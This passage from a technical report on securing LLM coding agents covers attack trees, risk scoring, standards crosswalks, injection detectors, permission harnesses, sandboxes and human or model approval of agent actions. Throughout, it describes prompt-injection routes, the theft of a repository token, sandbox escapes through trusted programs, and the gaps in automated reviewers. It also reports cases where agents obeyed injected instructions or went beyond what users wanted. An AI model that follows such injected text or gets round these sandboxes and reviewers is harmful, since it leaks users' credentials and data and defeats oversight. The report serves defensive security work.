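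A cut set is a group of leaves whose blocking stops every attack in the tree. It is minimal if leaving any one of them open would let an attack through. (Reliability engineers use the same term in fault trees for almost the opposite, a group of failures that together cause the accident.)

The running example has three minimal cut sets:

- {L1, L2, L3}, every way to steer the agent
- {L4}, the only way to get hold of the token
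- {L5, L6, L7}, every way to send the token out

Every cut set has to include all the leaves of at least one objective. An attack needs one leaf from each objective, so if the team leaves at least one leaf open under every objective, those open leaves form a complete attack.

For a larger tree, the team can find the cut sets by swapping every AND with OR and every OR with AND, and then listing the attacks on the new tree. Here the swapped tree is

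(L1 AND L2 AND L3) OR L4 OR (L5 AND L6 AND L7).

The cut sets are only as complete as the tree. If the token is also in a file on disk, that file is a new leaf, L8, and the team has to block L4 and L8 together.

The smallest cut set doesn't always need the fewest controls, because one control can cover several leaves. For example, requiring a maintainer to approve an outsider's issue or pull request before the workflow starts the agent would cover both L1 and L2. A control can also take away something the agent needs. In the OpenClaw case study, the read-only database role prevents the faulty cancellation but also prevents correct ones. Van hamme and colleagues list an alternative in which the agent makes the change inside a database transaction and a person confirms it before it becomes permanent. The agent can then still make cancellations, but this control works only if the person notices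 the missing condition.

Schneider recommends at least two independent controls for every high-priority node, so that the node stays blocked if one control fails. Doing this for all seven leaves would take up to 14 controls. It seems more efficient to close one cut set completely and then use a different one as a backup. If the team keeps the token away from the agent and also restricts all three ways out, an overlooked copy of the token doesn't immediately lead to a leak.

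### Re-rating the running example

The team can apply MATRA's tables again to see how each choice affects the rating. In the table below, blocking a leaf means adding a control that leaves it with a Low residual success likelihood. The impact stays High throughout.

| Leaves blocked | Steer the agent | Read the token | Send it out | Overall likelihood | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | High | High | High | High | 9 |
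| L6 (network) | High | High | High | High | 9 |
| L5 and L6 | High | High | High | High | 9 |
| L4 (token) | High | Moderate | High | Moderate | 6 |
| L5, L6 and L7 | High | High | Moderate | Moderate | 6 |
| L1, L2 and L3 | Moderate | High | High | Moderate | 6 |
| All seven | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | 6 |

Blocking the network lowers L6 from High to Moderate, but the objective stays High because the agent can still post a public comment (L5). Adding a control for L5 doesn't lower the objective's rating either, since L7 is still open.

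Removing the token from the agent's environment lowers the likelihood of L4 from High to Moderate. No other leaf can replace L4, so the scenario's likelihood also falls to Moderate and its risk falls to 6. The likelihood can't fall further because MATRA sets a floor for steps that require little skill.

The 6 allows for the possibility that the control fails, for instance because a copy of the token remains in a configuration file. Once a search shows that the agent can't reach any copy, the team can delete L4, which also removes all nine attacks.

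The last row of the table shows a weakness of the method. Blocking all seven leaves gives the same rating as blocking L4 alone, because the overall likelihood is the lowest of the three objectives' likelihoods, and all three are Moderate. Suppose that each blocked objective still succeeds 20% of the time, independently of the others, and an unblocked one always succeeds. Blocking one objective leaves a 20% chance of losing the token, while blocking all three leaves 0.2³ = 0.8%. A team that judged its backup controls by the rating alone would conclude they were useless.

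### Attack-defence trees

An attack-defence tree puts the controls into the drawing, as nodes attached to the steps they counter. With four of the controls from the mapping table, the running example looks like this:

```
ROOT: An outsider obtains the repository token  (AND)
├─ Objective 1: Steer the agent  (OR)
│  ├─ L1  Hidden comment in an issue   <-- strip hidden text
│  ├─ L2  Text in a pull request
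│  └─ L3  Malicious plugin             <-- verify the commit
├─ Objective 2: Get hold of the token
│  └─ L4  Read it from the environment <-- separate process
└─ Objective 3: Send the token out  (OR)
   ├─ L5  Public comment
   ├─ L6  Network request              <-- list of allowed hosts
   └─ L7  Workflow log
```

A reader can see at once that only the second objective has no open leaf.

Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) add numbers to such trees in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* Their example is again the medical system, where a prompt injection changes the clinical advice. They divide each attack into preconditions, which give the attacker a foothold, and an execution step that uses it. In this attack, the foothold is control over what reaches the model, and the execution step is the injection.

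Each step gets an exploitability score from version 3.1 of CVSS:

*E* = 8.22 × *AV* × *AC* × *PR* × *UI*.

The four factors are how close the attacker has to be (attack vector), how difficult the conditions are (attack complexity), what access the attacker needs beforehand (privileges required), and whether a legitimate user has to do something (user interaction). The maximum score is 3.89, for a low-complexity attack over the network that needs no prior access and no action by a user. Nagaraja and Bahsi take the factors for each step from a similar published vulnerability.

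The scores combine as MATRA's grades do, so the path from foothold to injection takes the lower of its two scores. There are five ways to get the foothold:

| Way to control the prompt | Score | Control | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take over a user's machine | 3.89 | Endpoint protection | 2.22 |
| | | Also tie sessions to approved devices | 1.62 |
| Take over a user's account | 2.84 | Multi-factor login | 1.23 |
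| | | Also short-lived sessions | 0.71 |
| Be a malicious user | 2.84 | Narrower permissions for each role | 1.23 |
| Intercept the web session | 2.22 | | |
| Steal a session or interface key | 2.07 | | |

Without controls, the highest of the five scores is 3.89. The injection step also scores 3.89, so the path does too. Adding 3.60 for impact gives 7.5 out of 10, which is High on the CVSS scale. Multi-factor login and short-lived sessions lower the account route's score to 0.71, but on their own they leave the foothold's score at 3.89 because the attacker can still take over a user's machine.

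Nagaraja and Bahsi compare four strategies: hardening the main preconditions, all the preconditions, the execution step, or both sides. Hardening all the preconditions or the execution step covers a cut set. Hardening only the main preconditions does not, and the remaining ones determine how easily the attacker gets a foothold. Each control also has a cost rating from 1 to 4, based on engineering work, infrastructure, running effort and inconvenience to users. Short-lived sessions are rated 2 and multi-factor login 3. A team can use these ratings to rank its options, but not to calculate a budget.

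Detection doesn't change the scores. Logging and alarms can shorten an attack or reduce the losses, but they don't make an attempt harder, so Nagaraja and Bahsi treat them separately. In the running example, the alarm on L7 would leave the likelihood unchanged unless it automatically revoked the token before anyone could use it.

The precision of these scores is misleading. Adding a human review step changes user interaction from "none" to "required", which always reduces the score by 27%, whether the reviewer reads every request or approves them all without reading them. The reduction comes from fixed weights in the CVSS formula, and nobody has measured it for this control.

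One of the rules can also make a system look safer than it is. Nagaraja and Bahsi assume that the injection is difficult unless most of the preconditions are easy. In an example with two easy preconditions, they harden one, which creates a tie. They resolve the tie as "difficult", a choice they call conservative, and this lowers the injection step's score from 2.84 to 1.62. But an attacker who uses the other precondition faces no new obstacle. A cautious team should score each combination of precondition and injection separately and keep the highest score.

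### From a leaf to an audit requirement

A team can also look for controls in a catalogue. Schneider labels each node of an attack tree with a risk from OWASP's Top 10 for agents, then looks up which requirements of the AIUC-1 standard apply to that risk. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company publishes AIUC-1, which has about 50 requirements. Accredited auditors issue AIUC-1 certificates that are valid for a year, with retests every quarter.

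OWASP's *AIUC-1* (2026), a crosswalk released in May, links requirements to the risks they address, and readers can look up either one from the other. A mapping is primary if the requirement directly addresses the core of the risk, and secondary if it plays a supporting part. Each mapping also has one of eight codes for what the control does, such as preventing, detecting or isolating.

With labels like those in Schneider's own example, the leaves of the running example lead to these requirements:

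| Leaf | OWASP risk | Primary requirements |
|---|---|---|
| L1, L2 | Agent Goal Hijack | B001, B002, B005, B006, C009, D003 |
| L3 | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | B008, E006, E009 |
| L4 | Identity and Privilege Abuse | B006, B007, B008, D003, E009 |
| L5, L6, L7 | Tool Misuse and Exploitation | A003, B006, B007, D003, D004, E009 |

B006, preventing unauthorised agent actions, applies to every leaf except L3. It is therefore an important requirement, but meeting it doesn't necessarily stop the attack. The token can be sent out in a comment, a network request or a log entry. These three routes have identical requirements but need different controls, so the catalogue is too coarse to show whether the team has closed all three.

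Schneider quotes OWASP's warning that the crosswalk "identifies relevance, not sufficiency". For example, one of the primary requirements for L3, the malicious plugin, is E006, which is about checking vendors. But E006 covers the companies that supply models, not plugin authors, so a team could meet it in full and still install a plugin from a stranger. The team may decide to apply the same checks to plugin authors, but it should record that as its own extension of the requirement.

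The team's control for L3 compares the installed plugin with the reviewed version. In May 2026, OWASP listed this kind of check among the gaps in AIUC-1. The standard's July release added an evidence item, B006.3, for detecting unauthorised changes to a tool's definition after approval. It is supplemental, so auditors examine it only if the organisation has included it in the audit's scope. It also covers only the tool's definition rather than the whole plugin, and a check on a tool's name and description won't detect changes to the code behind them.

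If no core requirement backs a control, Schneider marks it as a compensating control and records the tree node that justifies it. Without this note, someone who later revises the controls to match the standard may remove it as unnecessary.

OWASP found eight such gaps. Schneider compared them with the July release:

| Gap | In May 2026 | After the July release |
|---|---|---|
| Secure communication between agents | No requirement | No protection against replayed messages |
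| Agent identity and containment | No requirement | No kill switch |
| Supply chain attestation | Needed expansion | No signed tool manifests or version control for prompts |
| Containing cascading failures | No requirement | No separation of planning from execution |
| Tool infrastructure | No requirement | Mostly covered, but no check that tools do only what they advertise |
| Monitoring the running agent | Needed expansion | Monitoring is core, but sandboxing is supplemental |
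| Excessive use of resources | Needed expansion | No monitoring of abnormal spending |
| Fixed formats for inputs and outputs | Needed expansion | None between the agent and the model |

Magpie's threat model depends heavily on a sandbox, but a certificate doesn't by itself show that the agent runs in one. A customer would need to read the Statement of Applicability, which lists the parts of the standard that the audit covered.

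The crosswalk also goes out of date quickly, because AIUC-1 changes every quarter. It still refers to E007, a requirement on approving system changes that the standard has since retired. A team should look up each requirement in the current version of AIUC-1 before citing it.

### Steps shared by many attacks

MITRE used recorded attacks to decide where controls matter most. In February 2026, it investigated four OpenClaw incidents, broke each one down into techniques from its ATLAS catalogue, and combined them in one graph:

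- A researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet, read credentials from the configuration file, and gained full control of the container through the chat window.
- Researchers published a skill with a malicious prompt in OpenClaw's marketplace. They also exploited weaknesses in the marketplace's programming interface to make the skill look trustworthy, and it reached more than 4,000 downloads within an hour.
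- A crafted link allowed a web page to change the agent's settings, turn off confirmation prompts, leave the sandbox and run commands on the computer.
- HiddenLayer, a security company, showed that a web page could plant lasting instructions in the agent's future system prompts, which let an attacker keep sending it commands.

The recurring techniques were prompt injection, use of the agent's tools, and changes to the agent's configuration. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, calls such techniques chokepoints. Placing a control at a chokepoint is attractive because it could disrupt several attacks, including ones a team hasn't drawn in its attack trees.

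A technique can recur across incidents without being a cut set. L4 is a cut set in the running example because none of the nine attacks works without it. Prompt injection is common in the OpenClaw incidents, but the crafted link attacked the agent's settings through a forged web request, so even perfect resistance to injection would probably not have stopped it.

Four incidents are also a small sample. Security researchers found or demonstrated all of them within ten days, so the recurring techniques may reflect what researchers were looking for at the time. The graph is better evidence of what is possible in OpenClaw than of what criminals do most often.

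MITRE also lists mitigations for each technique. Restricting the agent's tools while it handles untrusted data appears under five techniques, from prompt injection to data destruction. The mitigation entry for changing the agent's configuration, one of the techniques that recurred, is "Still Under Investigation", as is the entry for escaping the sandbox. A team using the table has to find its own controls for these steps, such as keeping the configuration where the agent can't write to it.

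Even a completed row wouldn't show how well the mitigation works. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, where Sundar directs research, found a similar problem in ordinary security. It studied 144 detection rules for Windows and concluded that a list of the techniques they cover doesn't show how deep or how good that coverage is.

### Magpie's security properties

Magpie's maintainers have since added a different kind of record. They state what the software should guarantee, under which conditions, what a violation would look like and how serious it would be. The current threat model has 36 such properties, including these:

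| Property | Condition | Symptom of a violation | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can't read credential files or secret environment variables | The operator uses the secure setup | The agent or a sandboxed command can read a credential | Critical |
| Code that runs outside the sandbox comes only from places the agent and the opened repository can't write to | The operator hasn't approved the command to leave the sandbox | Code written by the agent or the repository runs outside without approval | Critical |
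| Every action that changes something waits for the operator's confirmation | The harness's prompts are on | A change happens without a prompt | High |
| agent-guard inspects every shell command before it runs | The operator has installed it | A guarded command runs without its check | Medium |

Each property also has a source. The project's own documentation supports 27 of them, and a maintainer confirmed the other nine on the record.

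This approach doesn't depend on anticipating the attack. In the running example, the mapping entry for L4 covers reading the token from the environment. If a researcher instead finds a copy of the token in a log file, the tree has no leaf for it, and people might disagree about whether it is a flaw. A property stating that the agent can't read the token settles the question, because the property is violated however the agent gets the token.

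The maintainers use the properties to sort vulnerability reports. Their example is a report that Magpie's GitLab tool follows a redirect to another host and sends the access token there. The tool is supported, an attacker on the network is in scope, and one property is that this tool doesn't forward credentials to a different host. The report is therefore valid and critical. If a report fits neither a property nor a reason for closing it, the maintainers treat that as a gap in the threat model and escalate it.

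The threat model also has 17 disclaimers about what Magpie does not guarantee. Many of them warn about a "false friend", a feature that looks like a stronger protection than it is. One example is agent-guard, which receives every shell command but checks only certain kinds, such as git and GitHub commands. Its checks don't cover a command that reads the operator's SSH keys. Another is the gateway that filters network traffic by host, which has the same weakness as the list of allowed hosts for L6. A team could easily have listed either feature in a mapping table as the answer to a stolen credential.

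Some of the conditions are demanding. The promise about credentials applies only with the secure setup, which Magpie recommends for most skills but requires only for the security ones. Without that setup, an agent might read every key on the operator's laptop and still not violate the property. Anyone who relies on a property should put its condition in the evidence column of the mapping and check it on their own machine.

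The severity tiers also can't replace risk ratings, because they measure how bad a violation would be but not how likely it is. A team can't use them to decide which of two critical properties to work on first. Magpie's maintainers have kept the older tables of threats and mitigations as an appendix, and some of the properties refer to them. For the token, a team could use the property to define what must never happen, and the L4 entry to record how the team prevents the one route it knows about.

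## Which controls work, and where do they fail?

A mitigation mapping lists what each control should do, but a team also needs to know how often the control succeeds and how much legitimate work it blocks. Controls can act on the text an agent reads, the actions it may propose, the commands it runs, the credentials and publishing rights in its environment, or the final approval. Researchers and vendors have measured most of these controls, but their tests differ so much that the results are more useful for finding each control's weaknesses than for ranking the controls.

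### Filtering what the agent reads

The simplest filter deletes text that people can't see. When Nakibly and Babo removed the HTML comments from the 43 attacks in their GitHub census and replayed them, none worked, not even against GPT-5.6 Luna, which had followed eight of the originals. GitHub removes HTML comments from issues and pull request comments before passing them to its Copilot cloud agent.

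The perfect score partly reflects the census, which covered only hidden text. The filter does nothing about instructions in visible text.

The filter also deletes useful text. Only about 2% of the hidden messages to AI agents in the census were attacks. Most of the others were notes that projects' own agents use to coordinate, and some set the language of an AI reviewer's comments or told agents to leave part of a form for people to fill in. Nakibly and Babo therefore recommend removing hidden text written by outsiders and keeping hidden text written by the project's members and bots. Such a filter also has to recognise the project's templates, because GitHub copies the templates' hidden comments into outsiders' issues.

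A detector is a classifier that scores each tool output and drops the ones that look like injections. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested 15 of them on outputs from two simulated agent environments, AgentDojo (office work, travel and banking) and τ-bench (customer service), and on BIPIA, an older collection of emails, tables and coding answers. Liu replayed the correct tool calls for each task without a language model, so the clean outputs were certain to be harmless. Four of the detectors show how much the results vary:

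| Detector | AgentDojo tasks stopped by false alarms | Caught in AgentDojo | Caught in τ-bench | Caught in BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prismor-1.5B | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

The false-alarm column shows results at each detector's default setting. For the other columns, Liu adjusted each detector until it flagged 1% of harmless outputs. At its default setting, PIGuard flagged even a plain confirmation that a password had been updated.

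Liu traces much of this pattern to training data. PIGuard's developers trained it on 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, so its 95.1% on that test largely reflects prior exposure to it. Horizon-Labs was trained on agent-style inputs and did best in both agent environments. Neither environment involves programming, so a team should test any detector on its own build logs and source files before relying on it.

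The attacks were also fixed in advance, so these detection rates are upper limits. *CodeSentinel* (2026) presents a detector made for code and tests it against attacks aimed at it. The detector's score, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.82 to 0.74 when the attacker added decoys, and to 0.66 when the attack targeted the step that picks out surprising text.

A false alarm rate of 1% is worse than it sounds. A project with 10,000 new items a month would get about 100 false alarms a month, while at GitHub's average rate it would receive a hidden attack once every 28 years. In a task with 100 tool outputs, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

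1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%,

if the alarms were independent. A detector that stops the task at every alarm would be unusable at that rate. Claude Code's injection detector instead adds a warning to the context and lets the agent continue, which makes a false alarm much cheaper but leaves the decision to the model.

General warnings do little to protect agents. Fu and colleagues warned agents that error messages and test output might contain unsafe instructions, but attacks through a malicious service still succeeded 94.7% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 66.0% against GPT-5.4-mini. A strict policy that listed the forbidden kinds of behaviour reduced these rates to 6.0% and 11.3%. Compared with the general warning, however, it also cut the completion rate on harmless versions of the tasks from 100% to 60.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 88.7% to 20.7% for GPT-5.4-mini.

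### Permissions outside the conversation

A harness can also let the model read anything and restrict what it may do afterwards. Bouras and colleagues built CapScope, a harness of this kind for work that a main agent divides among sub-agents. In the login repair, a runner runs the tests, a patcher edits the code and a verifier runs the tests again.

CapScope stores permissions as capabilities, written Cap[*e*, φ]. Here *e* is a kind of effect (read, write or execute), and φ is a test of the arguments, such as whether a file lies inside a certain folder. The harness carries out a tool proposal (*t*, **a**) only if the agent that made it holds a capability for which

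eff(*t*) = *e* and φ(**a**) is true,

where eff(*t*) is the effect of tool *t*. The permissions are set as follows:

1. Before any agent opens a file, a separate model call receives the developer's request and the names of the project's files. It predicts which permissions the task will need.
2. Ordinary code checks the prediction and freezes it as a ceiling for the whole task.
3. When the main agent delegates a step, it requests permissions for the sub-agent. The harness grants only those that fit under the ceiling.
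4. The harness checks every later tool call against the permissions of the agent making it.

For the login repair, the permission ceiling allows reading the project, writing to its source folder, and running the test program and a code checker. The runner may only read and run the tests. If the planted notice leads the runner to propose replacing the signing key, the harness blocks the edit because the runner can't write to any file. A single policy for the whole task would have to let the runner edit source files too, because the patcher needs to.

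Bouras and colleagues used five small Python repairs and put the malicious instruction in one of five places: a README, AGENTS.md, a skill, a source comment or the test output. They ran every combination three times under each of four sets of rules, for a total of 300 runs, all with the model qwen3.5-flash.

| Rules | Attack carried out | Repair completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
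| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One policy written for each task | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The fixed list blocked familiar dangers such as reading SSH keys or deleting whole folders. It made almost no difference because the attacks relied on ordinary project operations. Under CapScope, the model still proposed the attacker's action in 34 runs, so the improvement came from the harness.

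All three successful attacks under CapScope came through AGENTS.md, which the main agent reads before it delegates. Text injected there can influence which permissions the main agent requests for a sub-agent, and some grants were broader than the step needed. The permission ceiling limits the damage but can't prevent it if the attacker wants access the task also requires.

CapScope failed to complete seven repairs. In two, the initial prediction left out a necessary write permission. In two others, the runner found the right edit, but the edit never reached the patcher. The last three had working code but ran out of time. Much of the extra time probably went to retrying forbidden actions, which the model did repeatedly in 27 of the 34 runs with an attempted attack. A developer supervising the run could have stopped the model after the first refusal, or approved a permission that the prediction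 had missed.

These are small repairs with one model, and a large refactoring would make the prediction in step 1 much harder. CapScope also doesn't look inside a permitted command such as a test run, so the harness still needs a sandbox.

### Sandboxes and network limits

Claude Code's sandbox uses operating system features to restrict what commands can do. They can read files but write only inside the project folder, and by default they have no network access. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's own use, because the agent no longer has to ask before acting within these limits. Sandboxes are unusual among security controls in saving the user work, but the 84% figure doesn't measure how many attacks they stop.

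*How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal Anthropic exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prepared prompt into Claude Code. The prompt mixed routine setup steps with instructions to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside server. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. The instructions came from the user, so neither the model nor a detector had an obvious basis for flagging them. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file access and network traffic work in this situation.

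How well network limits work depends on what the permitted hosts can do. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, had to reach Anthropic's servers. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could give the agent an attacker's access key for those servers and have it upload the user's files to the attacker's account. The network filter allowed the upload because the address was approved. Anthropic now also checks that each request carries the session's own credential. A team that permits github.com has the same problem and could apply the same kind of check.

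Isolation also makes agents harder to monitor. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine that companies' security software can't inspect. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards but can't watch the agent live.

### Trusted programs outside the sandbox

A sandbox around the agent doesn't cover the other programs that use the same project. Editors, their extensions and version-control tools all read project files, and some of those files specify commands to run. If the sandbox lets the agent write such a file, a program outside the sandbox may later run the agent's commands with the developer's full permissions.

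Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, report seven ways around the sandboxes of four coding products, which they found at Pillar Security over several months and published in July:

| Product | Weakness | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Programs outside the sandbox acted on files the agent could write (three findings) | Fixed |
| Codex | The harness approved a command by its name, without considering its arguments | Fixed, with a bounty for the finders |
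| Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI | The agent could give orders to a powerful background service outside the sandbox | Fixed |
| Antigravity | The editor later ran a task file that the agent had written | Google lowered the severity |
| Antigravity | The sandbox permitted everything it didn't explicitly forbid | Google lowered the severity |

Google accepted both Antigravity reports as valid but considered the flaws difficult to exploit, because a developer would first have to trust a malicious repository. It did not patch them, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*. The trust requirement provides only weak protection, since developers often open unfamiliar repositories.

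Cohen and colleagues write that in almost every case the agent only had to write something that a trusted program would later use, but this clearly describes only four of the seven findings in their table. Pillar has a commercial interest in the claim because it sells a product that monitors this kind of handover, but the vendors' fixes support the general point.

Claude Code had a related weakness that let attacks take effect before the developer had agreed to trust the folder. Anthropic received three reports of such attacks between mid-2025 and January 2026. In the most direct case, the harness read the project's settings at startup and ran a command they contained. Claude Code now waits until the developer agrees before reading such settings.

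A team can close these routes by stopping the agent from changing files that other programs execute, or by running those programs under the same restrictions as the agent. The first option obstructs the agent when its task is to repair the build configuration. Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring explicit approval for such changes, which at least limits approval prompts to a small set of files.

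### GitHub Agentic Workflows

For an agent in a build pipeline, the most complete public design is GitHub Agentic Workflows. An ordinary GitHub workflow keeps its tokens in environment variables and configuration files that every process on the machine can read. This is the weakness behind L4 in the running example, where the agent reads the repository token from its environment. GitHub separates the agent from the tokens and from the right to publish anything:

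1. A compiler turns the project's description of the workflow into a fixed configuration, which lists the components, their permissions and the hosts they may contact.
2. The agent starts in its own container, an isolated environment on the workflow's temporary machine. It can read the machine's compilers and other tools but can't change them, and empty folders cover selected locations.
3. All its internet traffic passes through a firewall in a separate container.
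4. Requests to the language model go through a proxy that holds the access token for the model, so the agent never sees it.
5. Another container, the MCP gateway, starts the MCP servers and holds their credentials. Through it, the agent can read from GitHub but not write.
6. When the agent wants to post a comment or open a pull request, it places the proposal in a buffer.
7. After the agent has exited, ordinary software checks the buffer. It rejects types of action that the workflow doesn't allow, enforces a maximum number (three pull requests, for example), and removes secrets and unwanted content such as web addresses.
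8. Only proposals that pass every check reach GitHub. The firewall, the proxy and the gateway each keep logs, so investigators can reconstruct what happened.

In the running example, a hidden comment could still steer the agent. But the agent's environment would contain no token to read, the firewall would block unlisted hosts, and any public comment would have to pass the checks. These controls would stop the attack at two of its three objectives without relying on the model.

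GitHub describes a trade-off between security and usefulness when giving a coding agent the many programs it needs to build and test a project. Installing them all inside the container would mean opening the firewall to more hosts. Sharing the machine's existing tools as read-only files avoids that but exposes more of the machine to the agent.

Keeping a credential in a proxy stops the agent from stealing it, but the agent can still use it to fetch whatever the credential covers, so this design can't protect a project from permissions that are too broad. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) describes an attack that Noma Security disclosed in July 2026, in which a stranger posts one issue in a public repository and obtains data from the organisation's private ones. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent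 Into Leaking a Private Repo* attributes the failure to a workflow with too many permissions and a guardrail that the attacker could bypass with the right wording. A workflow that reads strangers' issues should therefore have no access to private repositories.

Similarly, the checks in step 7 can reject a fourth pull request or a comment that contains a token, but they can't distinguish a false label from a correct one. In the replay of the GitHub attacks, GPT-5.6 Luna applied an attacker's labels four times. Nakibly and Babo advise never letting a model's verdict open a security gate by itself.

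### Approval by people

Many teams rely on a person to catch what the other controls miss. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of these requests are harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, which suggests they examine some requests more closely than others.

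Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose production database was at risk. They also knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. Anthropic was promoting an alternative to manual approval, and the 13.6% figure may well be too low for an attentive expert. The decline over a session probably applies more widely, because it comes from comparing testers under the same conditions.

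Frequent permission prompts also lead people to turn them off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users have at some point either used that mode or turned off prompts for shell commands. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar habits at OpenAI, where a sizable minority of Codex users allowed every command that begins with "python". That rule permits almost anything, because a Python program can do whatever the user can.

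Apache Magpie's threat model relies on an operator who confirms each change, so the operator's attention matters. A few requests to merge code or change a key file could get real attention, but the hundredth request to run a shell command probably won't. A team that lists approval as a control should therefore record how many prompts a person sees in a day.

### Approval by another model

Claude Code and Codex now both offer a second model that approves or blocks actions in the user's place. Claude Code's version is called auto mode. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool outputs. The agent therefore can't use its explanations to persuade the reviewer to approve a harmful action, and hostile text in a web page or log never reaches the reviewer directly.

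The reviewer first runs a fast check that flags anything suspicious, then a slower one that reconsiders the flagged actions. In Anthropic's tests, the fast check alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Adding the slower check reduced false alarms to 0.4% but raised the share of missed cases to 17%. The 17% figure is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could be from about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but treated a vague request as permission. For example, a user who asks Claude to clean up a pull request hasn't necessarily authorised it to overwrite the history.

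In the experiment with the paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of dangerous commands. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, and the testers blocked only six that auto mode allowed. But Anthropic says auto mode is no replacement for careful human review of critical infrastructure.

Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a much worse result from a harder test, in which auto mode missed 81% of risky actions across 128 ambiguous system-administration scenarios. Many of the actions never reached the reviewer, because auto mode allows file edits inside the project without a check. Anthropic reasons that developers can review such edits in the project's history. The July sandbox findings make that exemption look riskier, since another program may act on an edited file before anyone reviews it.

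OpenAI's version, Auto-review, reviews only requests to act outside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate its effect with 10,000 actions from internal use, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. Auto-review approved 713 of the remaining 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and asked the user after the other three, whereas manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

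In tests with invented cases, OpenAI's Auto-review blocked 90.3% of actions that exceeded the user's wishes. It also blocked 99.3% of prompt-injected attempts to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. The prompt-injection figure falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, although OpenAI considers many of the missed cases too minor to block. OpenAI's testers also found ways to mislead the reviewer, and the company does not present it as a guarantee. The *Auto-review* documentation advises users who see too many routine requests to adjust the sandbox first, instead of teaching the reviewer to approve them.

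The percentages for auto mode and Auto-review come from different cases, so they can't show which reviewer is better. In both products, the reviewer should be used in addition to a sandbox, because without one, nothing else limits a command that the reviewer wrongly approves.

### Software limits or more resistant models?

Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, argue that training can never guarantee that a model keeps instructions and data apart, because an attacker can imitate any feature the model uses to recognise a genuine instruction. They conclude that some hostile text will always have a chance of working, so software outside the model must decide which actions may run.

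The argument is sound as far as it goes, but a non-zero chance can be very small. Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic commissioned, tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each against agents with access to a web browser:

| Model and mode | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 with auto mode | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models without a reviewer | 0.09% on average |
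| GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol without a reviewer | 19.03% |

Auto-review prevented about 70% of the attacks that worked on GPT-5.6 Sol, but the choice of model made a larger difference. The comparison isn't neutral, since Anthropic paid for it and OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time the results came out. It also used browser tasks instead of repositories. Still, the model's own resistance is more than a minor factor.

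A low attack success rate can add up over repeated attempts. On a Gray Swan benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5–6% of the time when the attacker had 100 attempts and could adapt. Repetition doesn't weaken a software limit in this way. If the agent has no token, an attacker can't get one from it, however many times they ask.

Software limits fail for other reasons, such as a forgotten file or a permission that is too broad. Bhattarai and Vu's guarantee applies only if the software is correct and checks every action, and the July findings show how hard that is. In Anthropic's experience, widely used isolation software held up, and the failures were in parts it had built itself. These failures are easier to fix permanently. Once Claude Code compared an installed plugin with the reviewed commit, Plugin4Shell no longer worked, however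 persuasive the plugin's text was.

Anthropic recommends containing the agent first and then steering the model's behaviour. The evidence supports that order for harms a team can define in advance, such as stolen credentials, deleted databases and data sent to unknown servers. A rule can block these without judging anyone's intentions.

Resistant models matter most when an attack uses an action the agent needs for its job. The patcher in the login repair must be able to edit source code. If a malicious comment in that code leads it to add a backdoor, the harness can't tell the backdoor from a repair. The team could forbid changes to the key file, but it can't list every line of code that would be dangerous to change. Bhattarai and Vu acknowledge that their design prevents forbidden actions but not harmful uses of permitted ones. The main defences are then a better model and a reviewer who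 reads the code.

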